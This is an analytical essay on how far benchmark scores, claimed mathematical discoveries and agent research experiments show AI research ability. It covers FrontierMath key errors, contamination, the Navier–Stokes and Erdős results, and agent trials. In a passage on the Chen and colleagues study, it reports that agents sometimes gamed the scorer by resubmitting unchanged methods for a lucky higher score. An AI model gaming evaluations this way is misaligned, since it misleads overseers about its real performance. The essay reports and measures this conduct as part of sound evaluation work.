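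*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5 had the top score on FrontierMath in September 2025, at just under 25%. On Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The later GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports 48% for a system of agents with no limit on computing. Epoch's staff entered the problems themselves, so the system's developers never saw them.

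Scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath then jumped. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a score of 88% for Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI's table lists 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems now in the tier. Epoch had warned that some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved by AI "for decades".

### Wrong answers in the key

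Part of that jump came from corrections to the benchmark rather than better models. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch released a second version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

A wrong key puts a ceiling on the score of even a perfect solver:

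score = (1 − e) × a + e × b

Here e is the share of questions with a wrong key, a is the share of sound questions that the solver answers correctly, and b is the share of faulty questions on which it gives the same wrong answer as the key. A perfect solver has a = 1 and b = 0, so it scores 1 − e. If 10 keys out of 100 are wrong, it gets 90%. A weaker solver with a = 0.95 and b = 0 gets 85.5%. A model that has memorised the key, mistakes included, gets 100%.

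The table applies this to Epoch AI's counts. The last column assumes that every fault would have cost a perfect solver the point.

| Part of FrontierMath | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with a fault | Perfect solver's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 57% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 62% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 58% |

The real ceiling on scores was probably higher, because a solver can sometimes guess what a careless author meant. Greg Burnham of Epoch estimated in October 2025 that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time, and models had by then solved 57% of the problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a dated list of the institute's work. Almost exactly the same share of problems turned out to have no fault. The match may be partly luck, since the solved problems and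 the sound ones need not be the same, but errors in the answer key may explain some of what looked like a limit of the models.

The correction explains only part of the gap between GPT-5.4 Pro's score and Astra's. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4. If 38% of those problems were faulty and it scored nothing on them, it solved 18 of about 30 sound ones, or 60%. On that generous assumption, wrong answer keys account for about 22 points of the 60-point gap. Better models are the most likely explanation for most of the rest.

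Grading software can also be at fault. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found problems with two Tier 4 questions, one of them caused by a fault in its own grader, and gave GPT-5.2 Pro and other models credit for answers they had got right.

Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that AI models failed, and this filter favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. If, for illustration, 3% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong keys and nearly all of these passed the filter, about 2,100 of the 13,000 remaining questions, or 16%, would be faulty. Expert review was partly meant to catch these errors. According to Scale AI, the organisers also removed some questions after release and replaced a portion of them from a backup pool. If any wrong keys remain, a model that answers every question correctly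 would score below 100%, so one that levels off at 65% may be closer to the maximum than it appears.

### Questions seen in training

A model trained on a question and its answer may recall the answer instead of working it out. AI researchers call this contamination. Anyone can read GPQA and most of Humanity's Last Exam online, so both are clearly at risk. A model with a search tool might also find the answers during the test unless the testers block the relevant sites. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* describes a private set of extra questions for measuring how closely models have been fitted to the public ones.

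OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see much of it. This caused controversy when it became public after OpenAI had reported a result for its o3 model. Epoch and OpenAI replied that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems, according to *Thinking Machines*.

Outsiders don't have to rely on that promise alone, because Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists which private problems and solutions OpenAI could see. OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, with solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch held out the rest. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on the material OpenAI had. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI held and 42% of the others, which is the pattern a leak would produce. In Tier 4, it solved 7 of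 the 28 problems OpenAI could see (25%) and 11 of the 20 it couldn't (55%). Neither difference is statistically significant, and with so few Tier 4 problems, this check would only catch a large leak.

Anthropic's result is more reassuring, because only OpenAI had access and Fable 5 still scored 88% on Tier 4. Contamination might have added a few points to a model's score, but it is a poor explanation for the whole rise.

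Contamination also comes in degrees. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a range from reproducing a solution in the literature to combining known methods in a way that counts as legitimate research. Human experts also combine known methods, so a model that solves a new problem this way deserves credit.

### Which people the models have passed

GPQA's 65% is the average score of people who have PhDs or are working toward them. These are typical specialists, whereas Amodei's definition refers to Nobel winners. Two specialists besides the question's author answered each Diamond question correctly, so a well-chosen group of people can get every question right.

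Live Science reports that experts score around 90% on Humanity's Last Exam in their own fields. That figure is only a rough guide without details of who the experts were and how long they had, but it is well above any model's score. An expert sitting the whole examination would score much lower. If there were 100 equally weighted subjects, and the expert scored 90% in one and 5% in each of the others, the overall score would be about 6%. A model that scored 60% in every subject would have ten times the expert's overall score but would be clearly worse in the expert's own subject. The comparison within a subject would matter more to a laboratory that already employs twenty sonar specialists.

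A proper human baseline for Tier 4 would need a large team with months to spare. If each problem took one mathematician two days, the 41 private problems would take 82 working days, or about four months, and no mathematician specialises in every branch they cover. Giving people only an hour per problem would be far cheaper, but a contest with a model would then mostly measure speed.

### Olympiad questions and research tasks

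Automatic marking needs a short answer that is easy to check, and most research doesn't produce one. OpenAI's FrontierScience benchmark tests how much this matters by setting two kinds of task in physics, chemistry and biology. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*, 42 former olympiad medallists and national coaches wrote 100 questions in the style of the international science olympiads. The answer to each is a number, a formula or a single term. Another 45 scientists wrote 60 research tasks, which OpenAI expects to take at least three to five hours each. The model GPT-5 marks these out of ten against a detailed rubric.

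In the initial tests reported in *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 led with 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71% and 18%, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 66% and 16%. Each model scored at least three times as high on the olympiad questions, which have one short answer. The research tasks are also longer, so the format is not the only difference. The models had no web access, which a working scientist would have, and marking by an AI may also add errors.

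Those scores date from around the end of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. A newer test, Terminal-Bench-Science, has 70 scientific tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. OpenAI's September table shows GPT-5.6 Sol at 22.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 64.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a further gain of nine points for its newest model, which would put it at about 74%. FrontierScience's 25% therefore does not describe the models of late 2026. But Terminal-Bench-Science too leaves out much of what researchers do, because it includes only tasks whose results software can check.

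A correct final answer is also weak evidence that the model reasoned soundly. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* argues that it may come from pattern-matching or a shortcut. FrontierMath's designers tried to make their answers hard to guess, which helps, but a mathematician who guessed the right number would still need a proof to publish it. GPT-6 Astra missed only one private problem in Tier 4, but it settled just 3% of the open problems that Adamczewski and Bloom set, which required proofs.

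### What a near-perfect score supports

In May 2026, Burnham declared the classic reasoning benchmarks dead. According to Epoch AI, he argued that their successors must give up at least one of four features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who outperform the models. If he is right, experts no longer reliably beat the models on short, easily graded written questions. That is good evidence for the first of the five steps, beating experts at set tasks, but only for typical specialists and tasks of this kind.

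Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam as legacy evaluations. Its main index still includes a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, and the index's science section consists of Terminal-Bench-Science and a set of physics problems.

Someone already knew the answer to each question, so a perfect score shows only that a model has matched the question-writers as a group. The FrontierMath correction is limited evidence of ability beyond that, because the AI-assisted review helped find mistakes that the problems' expert authors and checkers had missed. However, people still had to confirm the mistakes, and finding an error in someone else's problem is easier than discovering a new result.

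High averages can also hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed every time across repeated attempts and close variants. Much of that drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get all four of four independent attempts right about 89% of the time. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which is a concern for using models to interpret satellite images.

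Scale AI, which helped make Humanity's Last Exam, says that a high score on it "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". A radar laboratory could still reasonably expect a high-scoring model to know the published physics of radar echoes as well as most of its staff.

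## Open problems and claimed discoveries

A problem is open if nobody in the field knows the answer, so a model that solves one has found something that the people who set it didn't know. Success on open problems is therefore the most direct evidence for the second of the five steps, producing new correct results. Contamination is also much less of a worry, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has written down.

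A problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, whose website catalogues Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains.

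Some problems are also open only because few people have tried them. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. They name three exceptions, all famous in their fields, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. Readers need to know who chose the problem, who checked the answer, how many other attempts failed, and how much of the answer was new to judge a claimed discovery.

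### How to check an answer nobody knew

The strictest check is a computer-checked proof in Lean, because nobody has to trust the model. But SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the result matters. For example, one Erdős problem asks about the "density" of a set of numbers, a word with at least three technical meanings. An AI agent settled the question for two of them, and it remains open for the third.

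Lean proofs can also be very long. The proof about unit distances took 18 pages in mathematical English and 1.2 million lines in Lean, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The Lean version was longer mainly because the argument relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain. A human reader would accept a reference to that result, but the formal version had to include a proof of it from first principles.

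Expert referees can judge whether an argument is original and whether it credits earlier work, which Lean can't check. The First Proof project used referees to grade AI answers to ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but never published. In its second round, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems without knowing their source. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best model got six or seven basically right. This method suits problems that are hard to formalise, but referees can disagree, and they have to grade a new set of answers for every new model.

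In experimental science, the equivalent of checking a proof is replication, in which another laboratory repeats the work with its own materials and equipment. This is usually much slower, and a failed replication can mean either that the finding was wrong or that the second team made a mistake.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, is the best-controlled test of AI on open mathematics so far. From the 652 unsolved problems then listed on his website, Bloom picked 68 that he considered important and difficult, and whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

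Each of five models got one attempt at each problem. An attempt ended when the model produced a proof or disproof that passed the check, spent $300, or worked for 72 hours. The models had no internet access but had 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Epoch ran the final check in a separate sealed environment, using software from Lean's developers that rejects a submission if it alters the problem, redefines one of its terms, or assumes what it has to prove.

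A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, which brought its total to five.

There are several ways to calculate what a solution cost. At $300 an attempt, the benchmark run would have cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each of the two solutions, but Epoch spent more. Its software used an older model's prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's, and the failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572 each. The run also produced a disproof of a third problem for $405, which Epoch left out of the score because it exceeded the limit. The second row of the table uses these corrected figures.

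| What the count includes | Spending | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run at the $300 limit | about $20,000 | 2 | about $10,000 |
| The same run at true prices | about $37,000 | 3 | about $12,000 |
| All attempts | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 |

If the $220,000 includes the first run, the last two problems cost roughly $90,000 each. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384, and nearly all the money went on failures. These are still not large sums for research. A mathematician in Generous and colleagues' example earned $20,000 a month, so $44,000 would pay for a little over two months of work. Mathematicians had already spent far longer than that on most of Bloom's problems.

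The third problem shows how much can be new in such a result. In the set 1, 2, 4, 8, every selection of numbers has a different total. In 1931, when he was 18, Erdős asked how small the largest number in such a set can be. Doubling each time gives a set of *n* numbers whose largest is half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians later found sets whose largest number is about 22% of 2ⁿ, and Erdős conjectured that the percentage could not fall below some fixed value. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the percentage can be made arbitrarily small if the set is large enough. Its proof doesn't specify how large the set must be, but Adamczewski and Bloom think a little more work could probably establish that.

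The repeated attempts also show that copies of one model can solve a problem in different ways, which is some evidence against the worry that they will all fail for the same reason. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, and on a first reading its six solutions contained three distinct arguments. But it solved none of the 56 unsolved problems that it tried two to five times each, for a total of 172 attempts. More copies seem to help with problems near the limit of a model's ability, but much less with harder ones.

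The 3% score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model that found a correct argument but couldn't put it into Lean in time got no credit. But Bloom had already chosen the questions, so the score doesn't measure whether Astra could choose them itself. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results) is often much harder than proving them. A military laboratory has a similar difficulty when it must decide which unexplained signal in its sonar data is worth a year's work.

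By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%), and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's next model.

### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI had already used that unreleased model on a much more famous problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations. These equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, meaning here that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for an answer.

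OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite under the Navier–Stokes equations. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, spinning faster as it shrinks. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid throughout, which the official version of the problem allows. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the result shows where the equations stop describing reality, but it doesn't by itself lead to a quieter submarine or a better wing.

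People directed much of the work. After hearing a rumour on 1 September that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems, OpenAI's staff set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. For the Navier–Stokes problem, they assigned some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first launch. The rumour may also have helped, because believing that someone has probably solved a problem is a reason to keep working on it.

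GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, and the translated proof passed Lean's check. Human checking of the 166-page paper was slower. In Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said he didn't think anyone had completely verified it, "certainly not on the human side". The Lean proof is strong evidence that the argument is correct, provided the formal statement matches the prize problem. People can check that match by reading the formal statement, which is far shorter than the paper.

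It is harder to tell how much of the idea was new. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had earlier seen a way to make the equations break down by using a part of them that others often overlooked. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up their approach with Anthropic's models and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic employee later credited with the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. By 15 August, they had used the approach to show that the Euler equations can break down.

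Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas, and then spent about $15 million of computing power on finding a solution. OpenAI denies this. It acknowledges that they were first to solve the version of the Euler problem with an outside force, and notes that its own agents solved the version without one. It also concedes that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this is unlikely. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement complaining that OpenAI had rushed out its announcement without properly citing earlier work.

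The dispute matters for the claim that agents can outdo the best experts. If the agents worked out the whole approach themselves, they did in days what the field had failed to do in decades. They may instead have been extremely fast collaborators who completed a human approach that was already close to success. That would still be very useful to a weapons laboratory, which usually has many half-finished ideas.

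OpenAI disclosed that its agents produced about 300 billion tokens of output across the wider effort (a token is a word or part of a word), including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The company announced no solution to the other five open Millennium problems. This does not clearly show that the agents were unable to solve them, because OpenAI moved agents away from those problems before the effort ended.

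### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a claimed resolution of a question from the 1940s about operator algebras. OpenAI estimated that a result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its paid service for hard problems.

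About 42% of the main results had a computer-checked proof when they came out, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). These checks are probably spread unevenly. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his field, found seven notable, and said that only one had a Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) also quotes his view that the community will need time to accept the results.

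OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traced the problem to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised fourteen more. Scientific American credited outside experts with finding the error, according to Infobae, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found it.

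Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but that can't be used as an error rate because nobody could have read the manuscripts properly in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

The papers are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, called some of them AI slop. A colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have put it in the bin. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, was less critical of the papers he looked at and thought they cited other people's work better. An independent advisory group of mathematicians recommended how OpenAI should release the results but has not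 endorsed them, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

An OpenAI manuscript argues that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann Hypothesis implies this and much more, so if the November proof by Claude and Alpöge holds, OpenAI's claim is true even if the manuscript's own proof contains a mistake.

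It isn't clear who chose all the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected that the model had posed some of them itself, because they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of questions so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI didn't reply to the magazine on this point. If the mathematicians are right, this would be some of the first evidence that a model can find good questions as well as answer them. FrontierMath Erdős doesn't test the ability to find questions.

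OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The work on the zeta function was one exception to the usual procedure, and people edited its text. Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until the company releases the model and others can reproduce the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

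Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is evidence of a different ability, that of turning a known proof into one a computer can verify. The theorem rules out any positive whole-number cube that is the sum of two others, and does the same for every higher power. Andrew Wiles had already proved it on paper in the 1990s. Converting a proof this way is demanding, as the 1.2 million lines for the unit distance proof suggest, and a model that does it well could help check OpenAI's unformalised manuscripts. But a military laboratory couldn't infer from this ability that the model would find a theorem nobody had proved.

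### Failures that nobody reports

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not", so nobody knows the success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom add that companies often don't disclose what their results cost or how much mathematicians guided the model. The few projects that disclosed how many problems they tried give a rough idea of the success rate.

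| Project | Problems tried | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős, benchmark run with GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts with GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 5 | 7% |
| An earlier search through formalised Erdős problems, by Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 statements | 9 statements | 3% |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372 families of results | about 9% |

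The shares aren't directly comparable, because the problems differ in difficulty. Successes are also hard to count in two of the projects. Tsoukalas and colleagues settled nine statements from seven Erdős problems, but unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so its model may have solved others among the 4,000. However, some of the 372 families contain only partial progress. The figure of 4,000 comes from OpenAI's repository, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

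Unreported failures are more misleading when nobody has formally checked the successes. Suppose a model tries 4,000 problems, solves 300 of them correctly, and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the other 3,700. Its owner would announce 374 results, of which 74, or about 20%, would be false. That share grows as the model tries more problems it can't solve. These numbers are invented, but they show why Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve. If the proofs are checked in Lean, the wrong ones are rejected and the failures affect only the cost.

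A list of failures would also help show which abilities are new. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten results by Astra, which was then unreleased. The model supplied the mathematical arguments, and OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, which had already been released, proved one of the ten in ordinary chat sessions. Zvi concluded in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the barrier is often just asking the right question. That is plausible, although the later users had the advantage of knowing which problems an AI could solve.

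### Discoveries in the laboratory

Inventing a sensor or a new material is closer to experimental science than to pure mathematics, but the evidence from experimental science is thinner. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

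Other laboratories can test whether the enzymes do what Anthropic claims, but establishing who had the idea would require a record of what the Copenhagen researchers told Claude, when they told it, and what Claude added. If the researchers had already identified the system and Claude helped to interpret their data, this is a case of uplift for experts. If Claude picked out the system from published data without their help, it would be much closer to an independent discovery. Calculating a success rate would also require a count of the other candidates that Claude proposed and that failed.

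Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described the Navier–Stokes dispute as raising the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. The enzyme dispute raises the same question, and weapons laboratories have even more reason to worry about it.

One way around the problem of credit is to ask an AI about a result that scientists have obtained but not yet published. A team at Imperial College London did this in 2025 with Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose and rank hypotheses. The team had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the answer from the team's experiments, though the scientists had chosen the question and some of the clues were already in print. Other laboratories tested drugs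 that the system had suggested for a form of leukaemia. Some inhibited cancer cells in a dish, but most drugs that do this never become treatments.

Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, built Kosmos, a system that reads papers and analyses data for hours at a time. In the company's 2025 evaluation, independent scientists judged about 79% of the statements in Kosmos's reports to be accurate. The company highlighted seven discoveries and presented four of them as new. The other three reproduced findings that people had already made.

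An accuracy of 79% is useful to a scientist who can check each statement, but much less useful when conclusions build on one another. If an argument needed five such statements and their errors were independent, all five would be right only about 31% of the time. Finding any errors can take weeks of lab work in biology or weeks at sea in undersea sensing.

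## Experiments and records of agents doing research

In a designed comparison, researchers fix the tasks, budget and judges in advance, so the results can show how many attempts failed and how much people helped. Most of these comparisons test agents on AI research, where every experiment can run on a computer. AI companies have also begun to publish records of how much of their research is done by agents.

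### Research questions without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors graded the result as they would a conference submission. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

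An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and the open web for each of two research questions. The first was about the "personas" of language models and how far people can control them. The second asked for a detector that warns when a model's incoming data differ from its training data. On a scale from 1 to 6, the researchers gave the persona paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1, both clear rejections.

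The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the team's collaborators. Of the 11 who answered a question beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The team also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to its own early ideas.

The agents did badly once those hypotheses ran into trouble. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left but spent them on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap". The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults human experts later found, but the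 agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents used less than half of their model budget.

A sonar laboratory that delegated a question in this way might abandon a detection method that works because of one badly chosen trial. The agent's thorough negative paper could then discourage anyone from trying the method again.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Nobody asked people to answer the same questions in six days, so there was no human baseline. The original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing power. The result shows that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, but many human researchers would also fail to produce one in a week.

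The team discloses that some of its core members, including Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. As a check, the team gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw most of the same failures, although this agent used its whole budget in just over two days. Stronger models have come out since. The team could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

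A test that is easier to run is to submit AI-written papers to a conference without telling reviewers that AI wrote them. Kirgis and colleagues explain why acceptance proves little. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the review were repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If 20 weak papers each have a 10% chance of acceptance, there is an 88% chance that at least one will be accepted.

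### Problems that software can score

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better when software could score its work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score, shared the result with the others and tried again.

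The score is based on how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. If a model behaves well on 60% of test questions and training raises this to 80%, the method has closed half of the gap to 100%. Each kind of behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the agents' target was the geometric mean of the gaps closed, which discourages methods that fix one benchmark and neglect the rest. For two benchmarks, this is the square root of the two shares multiplied together. A method that closed 64% of one gap and 4% of the other would score 16%, compared with an ordinary average of 34%.

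The agents found methods that reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour. The improvements carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research proposed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the people were paid $150 an hour.

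Chen and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with Anthropic, nevertheless decline to call this a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing a score, as researchers normally do. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 methods were equally good and random noise typically moved each score by two points, the top score would be about five points above the true value. The tests on unseen benchmarks show that the agents' methods worked, but not how large their lead over people was. The strongest researchers at leading laboratories might also have done better than these 28 people.

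These objections apply less to another of the team's results. Agents that started from a human idea in 30 runs did about as well as agents that chose their own direction in 30 others. Suggestions from experienced researchers therefore seem to add little on problems of this kind. But people had already decided which behaviours mattered and had built or chosen the benchmarks. In the two NeurIPS projects, the agents failed when they had to decide for themselves what evidence would settle the question.

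Solutions to some military problems seem easy to score. If a good simulator exists, agents can try thousands of antenna shapes or flight-control programs and keep the best. The choice of which question to pursue is much harder to score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when research is hard to check, it may contain systematic errors that people and agents both miss, and so produce false confidence. They are writing about AI safety research, but a weapons programme that can't test its product before a war has a similar problem.

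Agents also sometimes cheat on scored problems. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) for this. In most of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The team excluded the flagged attempts, and none was a method it reported as best.

### Novices in a laboratory

Unlike these two experiments, a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the leading language models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

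Four people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), so the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, this result does not show that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a large reduction in the success rate, no effect, or more than a doubling.

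The team planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The intermediate steps are more informative than the final outcome. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. On the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After the trial, the team pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, although this analysis was not planned in advance.

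Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. This may be because much of the difficulty was in manual technique, which is easier to learn from a video than from text. The novices also struggled to notice when a model gave them the wrong material or sequence. Experts might gain more, because they can spot such mistakes and ask better questions. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what a national weapons laboratory could gain from newer models.

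### Task length in human hours

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method. METR pays professionals to carry out tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. The curve falls from near 100% success on short tasks toward zero on long ones, and the horizon is the task length at which it crosses 50%.

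In a simple version, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/h)

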